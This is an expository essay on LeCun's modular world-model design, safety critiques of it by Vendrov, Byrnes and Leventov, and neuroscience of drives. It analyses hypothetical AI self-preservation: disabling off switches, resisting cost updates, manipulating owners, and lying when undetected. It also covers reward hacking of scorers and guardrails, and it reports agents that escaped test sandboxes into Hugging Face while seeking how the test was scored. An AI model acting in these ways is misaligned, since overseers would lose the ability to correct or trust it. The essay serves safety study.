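He also told his audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (金融界, 2026) reports that he thinks recent security incidents involving AI agents mainly exposed weak safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the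 risk.

In the best-known of these incidents, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked them to do and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". The sandboxes clearly failed, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This looks more like a means the agents found for themselves than a task anyone gave them. The agents were language models, so the incident doesn't test LeCun's own design.

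LeCun expects people to stay in charge of machines even when the machines are better at solving individual problems. In his conversation with Manyika, he compares scientists who use such systems to the head of a research team whose members are smarter than their boss. A boss can direct such a team because its members accept direction. In LeCun's design, the guardrail for submission to humans would have to make the machines accept direction too.

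### Testing the parts and testing the whole

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), AI researcher Ivan Vendrov compares the design to a self-driving car. Engineers can understand and debug each component of the car separately, but the components interact with one another and with an enormous variety of roads, so the whole car needs continued testing and backup systems.

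The main advantage is that the machine makes explicit plans. If researchers learned to interpret the latent states in the world model, a separate program could check each plan for catastrophic outcomes before the machine acted. Researchers could also explain an action by pointing to the low-cost state that the machine expected it to produce. This would be much harder with a network that maps camera images directly to movements. Vendrov acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to predict and avoid such checks, but he thinks the design would still give people a big advantage.

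He is less optimistic about predicting the machine's behaviour from its drives. Most of the machine's intelligence is in the world model, and the drives are fairly simple, so dangerous behaviour may appear only when the two are combined. A robot with drives to keep the floor dry and to stay near people might block the bathroom door when someone wants a shower, although neither drive would cause trouble alone.

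Finding such combinations could be expensive. Vendrov uses an engineering rule of thumb that each extra nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten. Going from 99 to 99.999 per cent would therefore cost 1,000 times as much, and he suspects that the cost could rise even faster for AI. He concludes that safety would depend mostly on choices made by the people who deploy the system, such as how much power they give it, how far ahead they let it plan and how thoroughly they check its plans. Those are limits on resources and time, as in Drexler's account of bounded services, and a fixed cost module doesn't provide them.

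In a comment on the essay, Byrnes disagreed about the priorities. He thinks the most important question is whether the agent is trying to cause a catastrophe, and that developers can influence this by choosing its drives and training environment. However, Vendrov had noticed that LeCun doesn't specify the guardrail terms he mentions or how the configurator would learn to adjust them.

### Why ordinary drives give reasons to resist control

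Byrnes published a detailed criticism of LeCun's paper in 2023. He objects mainly to the contents of the intrinsic cost. He begins with instrumental convergence, the thesis that Drexler disputed for bounded tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot that has to fetch coffee, remarking that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Byrnes adds that an agent has reason to prevent others from changing its goals.

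LeCun's suggestions for the intrinsic cost include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that each gives the machine a reason to resist control:

- A robot with a cost for low battery charge may predict that its owner won't always recharge it. It then has a reason to manipulate the owner, or to find a way to recharge without permission.
- A robot with a cost for pain has a reason to gain power over people who might hurt it or fail to protect it.
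- A curious robot may predict that people won't give it enough interesting things to do, so it has a reason to escape their supervision.

LeCun also suggests rewarding actions that have an observable effect on the world, which could make influence attractive for its own sake.

The strength of these reasons depends partly on how long the objective lasts. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching one cup of coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. Any penalty above 0.05 for disabling the switch therefore makes leaving it alone the better option.

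Now suppose the robot can earn a reward of 1 every day for 1,000 days, and each morning there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 19.

If it disables the switch, the total is 1,000, so the penalty must now exceed 981. LeCun's agent resembles the second robot, because its ultimate goal is to minimise its intrinsic cost "over the long run". Making the cost module immutable keeps the objective the same but does not limit how long the agent pursues it or what resources it uses.

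A strict rule against disabling the off switch would be safer than a penalty. But the rule would also have to cover hiding the remote control, running a copy on another computer, and persuading the owner that a shutdown would be dangerous.

LeCun argued in a 2019 Facebook debate with Russell about the coffee example that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He also thought designers should be able to add new terms to the objective when they discovered bad behaviour. A reader of Vendrov's essay describes this approach as relying on safeguards that let people recover from mistakes, instead of trying to get the machine's values right in advance.

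That approach is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, which requires that the intrinsic cost not be changed from outside. This rule prevents designers from correcting their mistakes in the cost, but allowing changes may give the machine a reason to stop them. Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost penalizes dust but not noise, and the robot predicts that its designers will soon add a penalty for noise. After the update it would vacuum less and the house would become dustier, so its current cost gives it a reason to avoid the update.

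The configurator could still change the weights on existing drives. Vendrov pointed out that the agent's cost function might therefore change over time, which could make its choices inconsistent. The reader he was debating answered that the agent would still choose the plan with the lowest expected cost at each moment, and that this could be enough to make it seek power.

Byrnes raises objections to two possible solutions. The first is to remove hunger, pain and curiosity from the cost module. But the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals create similar incentives. For example, a machine that wants to design a better solar cell also needs electricity, equipment and time. The second is to treat machines well, as people would a good employee, so that they have no reason to rebel. But good employees have motives besides hunger, pain and curiosity, such as friendship and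 a wish to follow social norms. A sociopath who is treated kindly may cooperate only while it serves their interests.

### What code would produce kindness?

LeCun proposes social drives to balance the selfish ones. Byrnes thinks a machine with both might have conflicting motives, as people do, and sees no strong reason to expect the social drives to prevail. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to build social drives. They are possible in principle, since most human brains must contain some mechanism for kindness, but LeCun describes his version in only a few phrases.

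Byrnes therefore guesses how engineers might turn those phrases into a working module:

1. They record video and sound from the robot's point of view.
2. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are happy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
3. The engineers combine the ratings into one score, with a negative weight on pain.
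4. They train a network to predict this score for any new frame.
5. They freeze the network's weights and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they are so delirious that they constantly thank it. If the score is the sum of the first four ratings minus the fifth, a pleasant dinner party might receive 9, 7, 9, 2 and 1, for a score of 26, while the drugged people might receive four 10s and a 1, for a score of 39.

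The machine wouldn't necessarily try to bring about the scene just because it scores highly, since in Byrnes's model a brain doesn't learn to want a drug it has never tried. But this protection may be weaker in LeCun's design, where the intrinsic cost can score imagined states directly. If the world model predicted the scene accurately, the planner could find its high score before the machine had ever experienced the scene.

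The scoring system is Byrnes's reconstruction, and he invited LeCun to write down something more specific. Better questions, such as whether people had consented, might exclude the drugged patients. Byrnes's broader objection would still apply, because the system must score situations that its human raters never saw.

### A planner that searches for mistakes

Two parts of the machine have to generalise correctly. The frozen scorer learned from frames people rated and must give sensible scores in new situations. The critic learned from the costs the machine has experienced so far and must predict the scorer's response to new plans. AI safety researchers call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment, though they use both terms in several ways.

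Byrnes illustrates the first problem with a machine that makes films. The machine finds that videos of happy people improve its score, because the scorer reacts to them much as it does to real people. When it starts making its own videos and adjusting the settings, it finds that certain strange textures produce an extremely good score. From then on, its goal is to watch these textures on a loop. The intrinsic cost hasn't changed, but the machine has found an input that the scorer misjudges. This could become dangerous if someone tried to turn the video off, because the machine would have a reason to stop them.

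The critic can make similar mistakes about plans, and a more thorough search will find more of them, as with Bengio's guardrail. Suppose the critic scores 999 of 1,000 plans correctly but gives the lowest cost to the remaining one, which is harmful. A planner that compared all 1,000 would pick the harmful plan every time, while a machine that chose at random would pick it on average once in 1,000 decisions.

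LeCun's use of gradients may add to the problem. Researchers often create images that fool a neural network by calculating how small changes to each pixel affect the network's output, then repeatedly making the changes that move the output in the desired direction. LeCun's actor improves its plans with a similar calculation. It can't set each pixel directly because it has to work through the world model, but it can also exploit the world model's errors.

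A designer could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans, which the scorer and critic are most likely to misjudge. Byrnes thinks some version of this idea may be promising. But the obvious versions would also discourage the machine from learning new things or doing original research, which is much of what people want from advanced AI.

One reader of Vendrov's essay compared LeCun's attitude to that of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who also favours building systems, testing them and correcting what goes wrong. Byrnes thinks this is too optimistic. He argues that reproducing a failure in the laboratory wouldn't be enough to fix it, because nobody has a general method for making networks robust against inputs chosen to fool them. He compares LeCun's proposal to a plan for creating a new intelligent species that spends only a few sentences on whether the species would care about people. He would stop the rest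 of the project until someone had solved that problem.

The aviation comparison depends on being able to learn from failures. Engineers can ground an aircraft after an accident, and the aircraft doesn't try to keep flying. Developers could do the same with a clumsy kitchen robot. If LeCun is right that progress will be gradual, they may also find the serious problems in machines that are still easy to stop. His argument is weaker for a machine that can invent new technology and predict its developers' response.

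### Changing the design

One reader objected that Byrnes had misread how the modules connect. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost receives latent states from the perception module and world model, rather than raw video. This could make some tricks harder, since a strange texture might disappear when the perception module reduces an image to a description of people and objects.

Byrnes replied that the latent states change as the machine learns, whereas the cost module is supposed to stay fixed. For example, one number in the latent state might be high whenever a person is nearby, and the cost module might use it to keep the robot's arm still. After further training, the same number might indicate that the fridge is open. The engineers could freeze the perception module, but then it couldn't learn new concepts. If they instead retrained the cost module to follow the changes, it would no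 longer be fixed. In Byrnes's model, the brainstem avoids the problem by having its own detector for an expanding dark shape, but it is much harder to detect whether a robot's owner has freely agreed to something.

McCluskey suggested starting with a model that predicts video and text, then using what it had learned to estimate how a typical person would feel in a given situation. Byrnes agreed that such pretraining usually helps and said he had assumed engineers would use it. Pretraining should make the scorer more accurate in ordinary situations, but it doesn't remove the planner's incentive to search for situations in which the scorer fails.

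Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed more substantial changes. He thinks a conflict between selfish and social drives could be useful, because a completely obedient machine would be dangerous in the hands of someone with bad intentions. He would add an Altruism Controller, a module that tracks how much each type of drive normally contributes to a plan. Battery power might dominate when a robot plans an arm movement, while people's happiness should dominate when it plans its day. If a plan for the day relied unusually heavily on gaining power or resources, the module would trigger further reasoning or have the configurator adjust the actor.

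This might catch a robot that spent a whole day collecting batteries. The film-making machine would be harder to catch because the scorer for social drives wrongly gives its videos high scores, so the controller would count the plan as unusually altruistic.

Leventov also suggests adding parts to the critic that check whether plans show good reasoning in fields such as ethics, psychology and game theory. He concedes that people disagree about these fields, that a network might not be able to learn them by imitation, and that a machine able to tamper with itself could alter any module, including the supposedly immutable cost module. He notes that other practical approaches to AI safety can't offer proof either. One reader replied that he would have no idea what code to write, even if a single person decided what counted as good reasoning.

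### Whether labelled modules help people oversee the system

Byrnes criticizes LeCun's cost module, but he thinks that separate modules are valuable for safety research. Engineers would know where the critic and the world model were stored, what each was for and how training updated it. Each might contain a trillion numbers that nobody understood, but engineers could still intervene in ways that a single network doesn't allow, such as retraining the critic without changing the world model.

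Another researcher answered that the labels could be misleading. The actor and critic might each develop a specialised model of the world, the actor might come to favour things that the critic doesn't, and values and planning might end up in the world model. Byrnes replied that he could call the reward function "function #5829" and still explain, step by step, why the system would be dangerous. This answers the objection to his warning, but it doesn't help an engineer who inspects the critic for the machine's values when some of those values are in the actor.

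LeCun's design has at least one gap in the cost module's control, because habits keep the cost weights that the planner used when it formed them. An engineer who looked only at the module's current weights could therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

Training the modules together could create more ways for the agent to escape the bounds set by the cost module. Vendrov warned that the world model or the configurator might learn policies of its own if every module were adjusted to reduce errors in the final cost. LeCun never says he would train the whole system this way, but Vendrov expected at least one phase of joint training because he doubted that the configurator could learn to coordinate modules that had each been trained in isolation.

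Some researchers worry about a more serious version of this, in which a module trained for one job develops a mesa-optimiser, a planner with its own goal. Byrnes is moderately optimistic that a world model can remain just a world model, because engineers can tailor its structure and training to prediction. Another reader argued that a system with a built-in planner has little need to develop a second one, but someone replied that optimising something may still help each module do its own job.

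Engineers could test for some of these leaks. They could freeze a trained system, reverse the sign of one cost term and see whether its behaviour reverses too. If the robot still avoided wet floors when the cost module was set to favour them, another part of the system would have to be causing the avoidance. If the behaviour did reverse, that would show that the preference comes from the cost module, but not whether it is a good preference.

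Vendrov and Byrnes also disagreed about how readable the modules would be. Vendrov thought researchers could probably learn to interpret the world model's latent states. Byrnes expected this to be extraordinarily hard, if not impossible, but even harder in other designs. He saw a large potential benefit, because if researchers could read the critic well enough, they could compare the machine's goals with those its designers intended and would not have to rely on a perfect intrinsic cost.

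### Designing better reward functions

Byrnes has kept working on what engineers should put in the cost module. In 2023 he guessed that the human equivalent would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, only some of which would matter for AI. In later posts he called for a research field devoted to reward-function design. Like Marblestone, he thinks AI researchers have neglected reward design in favour of learning algorithms.

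He argues that most reward functions in use share a weakness, because they depend only on the machine's outward behaviour and its results. Byrnes calls them "behaviourist". Suppose a machine gains 5 from a lie and loses 20 if someone catches it. With a probability p of being caught, the expected reward from lying is

5 − 20p,

which is positive whenever p is below 0.25. Training will discourage clumsy lies, but it will also reward the machine for lying when it can get away with it. Better detection lowers the number of successful lies without changing the lesson.

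Human social drives seem to work differently, because in Byrnes's model the steering subsystem also responds to thoughts. People can feel proud or ashamed when they imagine what someone they admire would think of them, even if that person will never find out. A designer might make a machine's reward depend partly on its thoughts, so that planning a secret lie would itself lower the reward. The reward function would then need to detect such plans reliably, which brings back the problem of reading latent states that change with learning.

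Byrnes considers resistance to human control likely by default but not inevitable. The most important exception he gives is a machine that wants to do what its supervisor wants. If the supervisor wanted to turn it off, resisting would defeat its goal. Instrumental convergence would still give it reasons to gather information or obtain equipment, but only in ways the supervisor would accept. Designers would have to create this motive without accidentally creating a desire for the supervisor's praise, which a machine could obtain by deception.

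Language models provide some evidence that machines can acquire sensible motives without anyone coding them. A reader of the 2023 criticism pointed out that GPT-4 could already reason about moral questions much as people do. Byrnes answered that GPT-4 was a different kind of system, and that he knew of no method for turning films or internet text into a plausible copy of the human brain's intrinsic cost. Language models have since become far more capable, and in ordinary use they usually interpret instructions sensibly. This counts against any claim that a capable AI must take its instructions literally, with disastrous results. It is weaker evidence about LeCun's design, because language models learned much of their good sense by imitating people, whereas his machine would choose whatever plan minimised its cost.

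Engineers could try to combine the two. Leventov's next proposal was to train LeCun's type of agent on the outputs of a language model that acts as an example of good behaviour. A language model could also serve as a guardrail by judging the outcomes that the world model predicts. It could recognise that the drugged patients hadn't consented, which the five ratings would miss. But the planner would still favour any harmful outcome that the language model mistook for a good one. Engineers would therefore have to test the guardrail on plans that a strong planner had selected to get past it, because good performance on everyday requests wouldn't show whether it could catch those plans.

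## Evidence from animals and patients

LeCun's machine and Byrnes's model of the brain both depend on specialised parts that share an evaluation. Neuroscientists have tested pieces of this idea by recording from groups of brain cells, switching them on, and studying people who have lost them. They have found that the parts cooperate a good deal, but also that some animals work hard against their own interests.

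### Dopamine as a shared teaching signal

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into many regions, including the striatum and the frontal cortex. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) brought together recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on, and then received a drop of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped when the juice was due.

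Schultz and colleagues explained this pattern with an equation from reinforcement learning:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t).

Here r is the reward, V is the predicted total of future rewards, γ is the discount factor, and δ is the prediction error. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. Before training, the monkey predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice then arrives as expected, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if it doesn't, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These values match the burst, the lack of a reaction and the drop. The critic in the kitchen robot learns from the same kind of error, with costs in place of rewards.

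Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded this way, and their responses were similar whether the monkey received juice or a piece of apple. Because these neurons connect to many regions, parts of the brain with different functions could all learn from one measure of success.

Schultz and colleagues pointed out, however, that a single number doesn't identify the reward, so an animal that learned from nothing else might approach food when it was thirsty. It also doesn't identify the source of the error, so one region might have to adjust because of another's bad prediction. They suggested that other brain structures supply the details of the reward, and that active regions may become more sensitive to dopamine than their neighbours. Engineers who train several modules on one final score have to solve the same problem.

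Recordings alone can't establish that the signal causes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a later experiment that tested this. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and researchers then add a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound because the food is no surprise. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the sound. Other researchers inhibited the neurons, which had the effect of a disappointing outcome.

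### A critic and an actor in the striatum

In *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004) looked for a critic and an actor in the human brain. They scanned people who repeatedly chose between two images, one of which led to fruit juice 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a second version, the computer chose and participants only indicated which image it had chosen. Both versions required people to predict juice, but only the first required them to learn which image to choose.

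In the ventral (lower) striatum, activity followed the prediction error in both versions, as expected of a critic. In part of the dorsal (upper) striatum, activity followed it only when people made their own choices, as expected of an actor. Brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen over areas containing many neurons, so the study could not distinguish the finer compartments within the striatum that some theories treat as actor and critic. Reaction times also gave only borderline evidence that people had learned the predictions in the version without choices.

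The participants didn't maximise their reward perfectly. They chose the better image 1.92 times as often as the worse one, which would bring juice on about 50 per cent of trials. Always choosing the better image would bring it on 60 per cent. Some of the difference arises because participants had to find out which image was better.

*Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reports that in rats the ventral striatum was critical for learning a skill, while the dorsal striatum mattered for performing it but not for learning it. This complicates the view that the dorsal striatum is the actor in an actor-critic system and the ventral striatum is the critic, because an actor has to both learn and perform. The paper proposes that the ventral striatum is a "director" instead of a critic. In both accounts, the two regions contribute different things to the same behaviour.

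### More than one dopamine signal

Recent experiments make it unlikely that dopamine carries a single number to the whole brain. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high tones. Dopamine followed the reward in the ventral striatum, but in the tail, at the back of the striatum, it followed the mouse's movements and didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

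Greenstreet and colleagues interpret the second signal as an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly it was predicted to do it. Suppose a mouse goes left half the time when it hears a low tone. A left turn then gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 95 per cent of the time, the error is only 0.05. The measured signal also shrank with practice, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. When they boosted dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a particular choice, the mice gradually came to favour that choice. The boost didn't affect the choice on that trial, and the mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received it.

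In the researchers' computer model, a system that learned only to repeat its own choices kept choosing at random, because it had only random choices to repeat. When they combined it with a system that learned from reward, the pair learned faster than the reward system alone. The repetition system stored the right answers that the reward system found. Results from the mice fit this account. Switching off neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, and the effects began to grow consistently once mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. But in the model, control passed from one system to the other only because the researchers made the reward system's actor fade when prediction errors were small.

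Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, recorded dopamine in four regions of the same seven mice. The mice had learned to expect water after a tone. When no water came, dopamine fell in the two striatal regions but rose in the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. An unpleasant puff of air raised it in all four, although a pure reward signal should have fallen. Bouchard and colleagues could explain most of this by treating dopamine in each region as a weighted sum,

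dopamine = β₁ × reward prediction error + β₂ × intensity of the stimulus,

with more weight on reward in the striatum and more on intensity elsewhere. The model assumes that a puff of air is a stronger stimulus than a drop of water, which is plausible but which they did not measure.

Other results also suggest that dopamine signals more than reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine in rats also reflects errors in predicting cues that have no value to the animal. In monkeys, *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* reports that dopamine varied with reward size at only 17 of 37 sites in the striatum. However, the reward signal is well established. Dudhabhate and Costa call it one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience,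 and place the clearest examples in neurons that project to the ventral striatum.

As with LeCun's modules, several teaching signals don't imply several competing agents. The repetition signal in mice indirectly helps them seek reward, by preserving choices that reward had reinforced. But the newer findings weaken any argument that the brain must act as one agent because a single number trains all of it.

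The equation for δ was an engineering method before anyone applied it to these neurons, so it works in machines. But it works for any reward, including one that ends after a single task, so we can't tell from the monkeys' neurons whether a machine that uses it will be bounded.

### Switching on a drive

Teaching signals change behaviour over many trials, but a drive can change it within minutes. Researchers can turn on some drives in mice by adding a light-sensitive protein to chosen neurons and then activating those neurons with light. They often target AGRP neurons in the hypothalamus, which become more active the longer an animal goes without food.

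Aponte and colleagues, in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), found that using light to activate only 800 AGRP neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes, without training. The mice ate more when the light reached more neurons, flashed more often or stayed on for longer, and they chose eating over drinking. The neurons are also necessary for feeding. *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* recounts that when several laboratories destroyed them in adult mice, the mice stopped eating to a life-threatening degree.

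Two further experiments make it unlikely that the light merely triggers chewing and swallowing. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* stimulated well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned off the light and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they would have after a night without food, and every mouse did so on its first trial. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* tested mice that could not walk to food because a device held their heads still. They had learned to lick for liquid food, and mice that had eaten their fill started licking again when the light came on. This result comes from 11 sessions with four mice. Stimulating the same few neurons thus led to different actions in different circumstances, as changing an objective would.

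Turning on the light is something like raising the weight on one term of the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design. The 800 neurons presumably contain no map of the cage or instructions for licking, which the rest of the brain supplies.

The comparison has limits because artificial hunger differs from natural hunger. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* describes how AGRP neurons in a hungry mouse fall quiet within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite, so some longer-lasting effect must keep it eating. Switching on hunger also doesn't always teach a lasting preference. In *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, researchers repeatedly activated the neurons while well-fed mice ate in a particular place. When the mice later returned there without the activation, they ate no more than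 other mice.

Other drives work like hunger too. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but when Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard activated a group of cells in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, in 2014, the males groomed the pups instead. Destroying the cells impaired parental care in both sexes. In 2025 the laboratory described two groups of cells nearby, one active while a mouse is alone and the other active when it rejoins its companions. The first promotes seeking company and the second seems to signal that the mouse has had enough, which suggests that the need for company is regulated somewhat like hunger.

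These experiments are the best evidence that a small evaluating part can redirect a whole animal's behavior. They are weaker evidence of how the brain would settle a conflict between drives, because the researchers usually activate one drive so strongly that it wins. They also can't show that every artificial agent has a part like this, since a network trained end to end might spread its preferences across all its weights.

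### One rule at a time

Hunger makes food attractive, but cooking a meal also requires doing things in order. ACT-R, a theory of human thought that the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed as a computer program, explains how specialised modules could carry out such a sequence. Its modules include ones for vision, hand movements and the memory of facts. Each has a buffer, which holds one item at a time, and the coordinating system has access only to what is in the buffers.

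A goal buffer holds the current aim and the progress made towards it. Coordination depends on a large set of if–then rules, called productions. Suppose someone is making tea. The goal buffer contains "make tea, next step: find the kettle", and the visual buffer contains "kettle on the left". A matching rule might be:

IF the next step is to find the kettle AND a kettle is in view, THEN reach for it AND set the next step to "fill the kettle".

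The rule sends a request to the movement module and updates the goal buffer so that different rules can match. Each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. The modules can work at the same time, so the person may look for a cup while recalling where the tea is, but only one rule can act in each cycle.

Several rules may match at once. ACT-R then favours the one with the highest utility, a learned number with a little random noise added. After a reward, the utility of each rule that led to it changes by

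U ← U + α(R − U),

where α is the learning rate and R is the reward minus the time it took to arrive. Suppose a rule has a utility of 4, a reward of 10 arrives three seconds after it acts, and α is 0.2. The effective reward is 7 and the new utility is 4 + 0.2 × (7 − 4) = 4.6. This is again a correction by prediction error, and it favours rules that succeed quickly.

ACT-R therefore coordinates behaviour in two ways. The goal buffer makes the choice of rule depend on the current aim, and the limit of one rule per cycle prevents two rules from issuing contradictory commands. LeCun's single world model engine has a similar effect. Like his configurator, ACT-R does not explain where the first goal comes from. In most ACT-R models, it comes from the researcher's instructions.

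ACT-R and several related theories have enough in common that researchers combined their shared features into a Common Model of Cognition. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* lists its five components and the brain regions that researchers have matched to them:

| Component | Brain region |
|---|---|
| Perception | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortex |
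| Long-term memory | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex |
| Procedural memory (the rules) | Basal ganglia, which include the striatum |
| Action | Motor cortex |

In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model on brain scans of 200 people who had performed seven kinds of task for the Human Connectome Project. They translated the model's connections into equations for how activity in each region should affect activity in the others. They did the same for six alternative arrangements, three of them hierarchies and three with a central hub. The Common Model fitted the scans best on every task.

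This is good evidence that one arrangement of parts serves many kinds of task. The arrangement did better than six others, but that doesn't establish that it is correct, and the scans can't show whether the brain contains anything like a production rule. The choice of regions also matters. Stocco and colleagues searched broad areas for the best spots, separately for each task. *The Structured Mind at Rest* narrowed this search by using regions that earlier studies had found active across many tasks, and extended the method to people resting in the scanner. The model also has only five components, so it treats sight and hearing as one.

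None of the five components is a source of motivation. A machine with only these parts might carry out whatever goal someone placed in its working memory and otherwise do nothing.

### Patients who start almost nothing

A rare kind of brain damage leaves people in a somewhat similar condition. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes loss of psychic self-activation, in which patients hardly move or speak on their own initiative, lose interest in things they used to enjoy, and report that their minds are empty. The cause is often damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. Some patients have no other cognitive problems. Prompting from another person can temporarily reverse the condition, but follow-up studies have found that patients recover little initiative.

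In akinetic mutism, a closely related state, a person is awake but barely moves or speaks. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* reports a patient who developed it after strokes in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. The patient had none of the movement problems that usually follow damage there, so paralysis can't explain the inactivity.

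Such patients can often do what someone asks but seldom start a task themselves. By the definitions used for AI systems, they keep many of the abilities of a service but lose much of what makes an agent. This suggests that connecting perception, language and memory isn't enough to produce sustained activity, and that something else has to activate them.

It is less clear whether the patients have lost their goals or have goals that no longer lead to action. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* favours the second explanation for at least some people with a related problem called adynamia, who know what they want to do and talk about their plans but can't get started. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises a proposal by Levy and Dubois that the damaged basal ganglia no longer amplify the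 signal that helps the prefrontal cortex select a thought or action. Similarly, in Byrnes's model, a thought that gets no positive valence fades before it can control movement.

Strokes rarely damage just one function. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who lost initiative, planned poorly and produced false memories after damage to the thalamus on both sides and to part of the striatum. In such cases, doctors can't be sure which injury caused which symptom. In a modular machine, an engineer can disable only one module and repeat the test many times.

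The evidence from patients also doesn't prove that an AI system without a built-in drive will stay passive, because a program can prompt the system all day. A person who responds only to prompts needs somebody else to keep prompting them.

### Chicks that chased their food away

A brain can also be strongly motivated and still fail to serve its goal. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, the psychologist Wayne Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a narrow alley with a food cup that moved whenever the chick did. For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far.

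If a chick starts at a distance d from the cup and walks a distance x towards it, while the cup moves k times as far in the same direction, the new distance is

d − x + kx = d + (k − 1)x.

For the control chicks k was 0.5, so the distance to the cup shrank by half a centimetre for every centimetre they walked towards it. For the others k was 2, so the distance grew by a centimetre. A chick that started 7.6 centimetres away and walked 5 centimetres towards the cup would then be 12.6 centimetres from it. It could reach the food only by walking 7.6 centimetres away from the cup.

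Each chick had 100 trials over ten days, with a minute for each trial. Hershberger ran one version in which only the cup moved and another in which the walls around the chick moved with the cup.

| What moved | Success when the cup moved half as far | Success when the cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and the chick's surroundings | 94% | 22% |

The unsuccessful chicks were not weak or slow, and some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned off the apparatus at the end, every group reached the food on at least 96 per cent of trials. Practice didn't reliably improve the chicks' success. In the version where only the cup moved, they at first learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape marking where the cup would meet them. Later they began turning towards the food too early, which sent it away again, and their success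 declined. A chick would peck at the wall as if it had lost interest in the food, then spin round and lunge at the cup.

One chick, No. 3, solved the problem. It stopped looking at the cup, stepped sideways along the alley until the tape was directly in front of it, and lowered its head to eat. It succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. But if it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the food away, as the other chicks did.

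The tendency to approach food seems largely innate. Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from birth so they never had a chance to approach and peck at food. The chicks still approached and pecked at a light that came on before food, but not at one that came on before sand.

Rather than interpret his results as a conflict between two modules, Hershberger thought that each chick chose what to approach and that a feedback loop automatically produced the steps. Reversing the effect of the steps made the loop work against the chick's aim, just as rewiring the heater did with the thermostat. Most of the chicks' approach behaviour therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, although Chick No. 3 came closer to passing.

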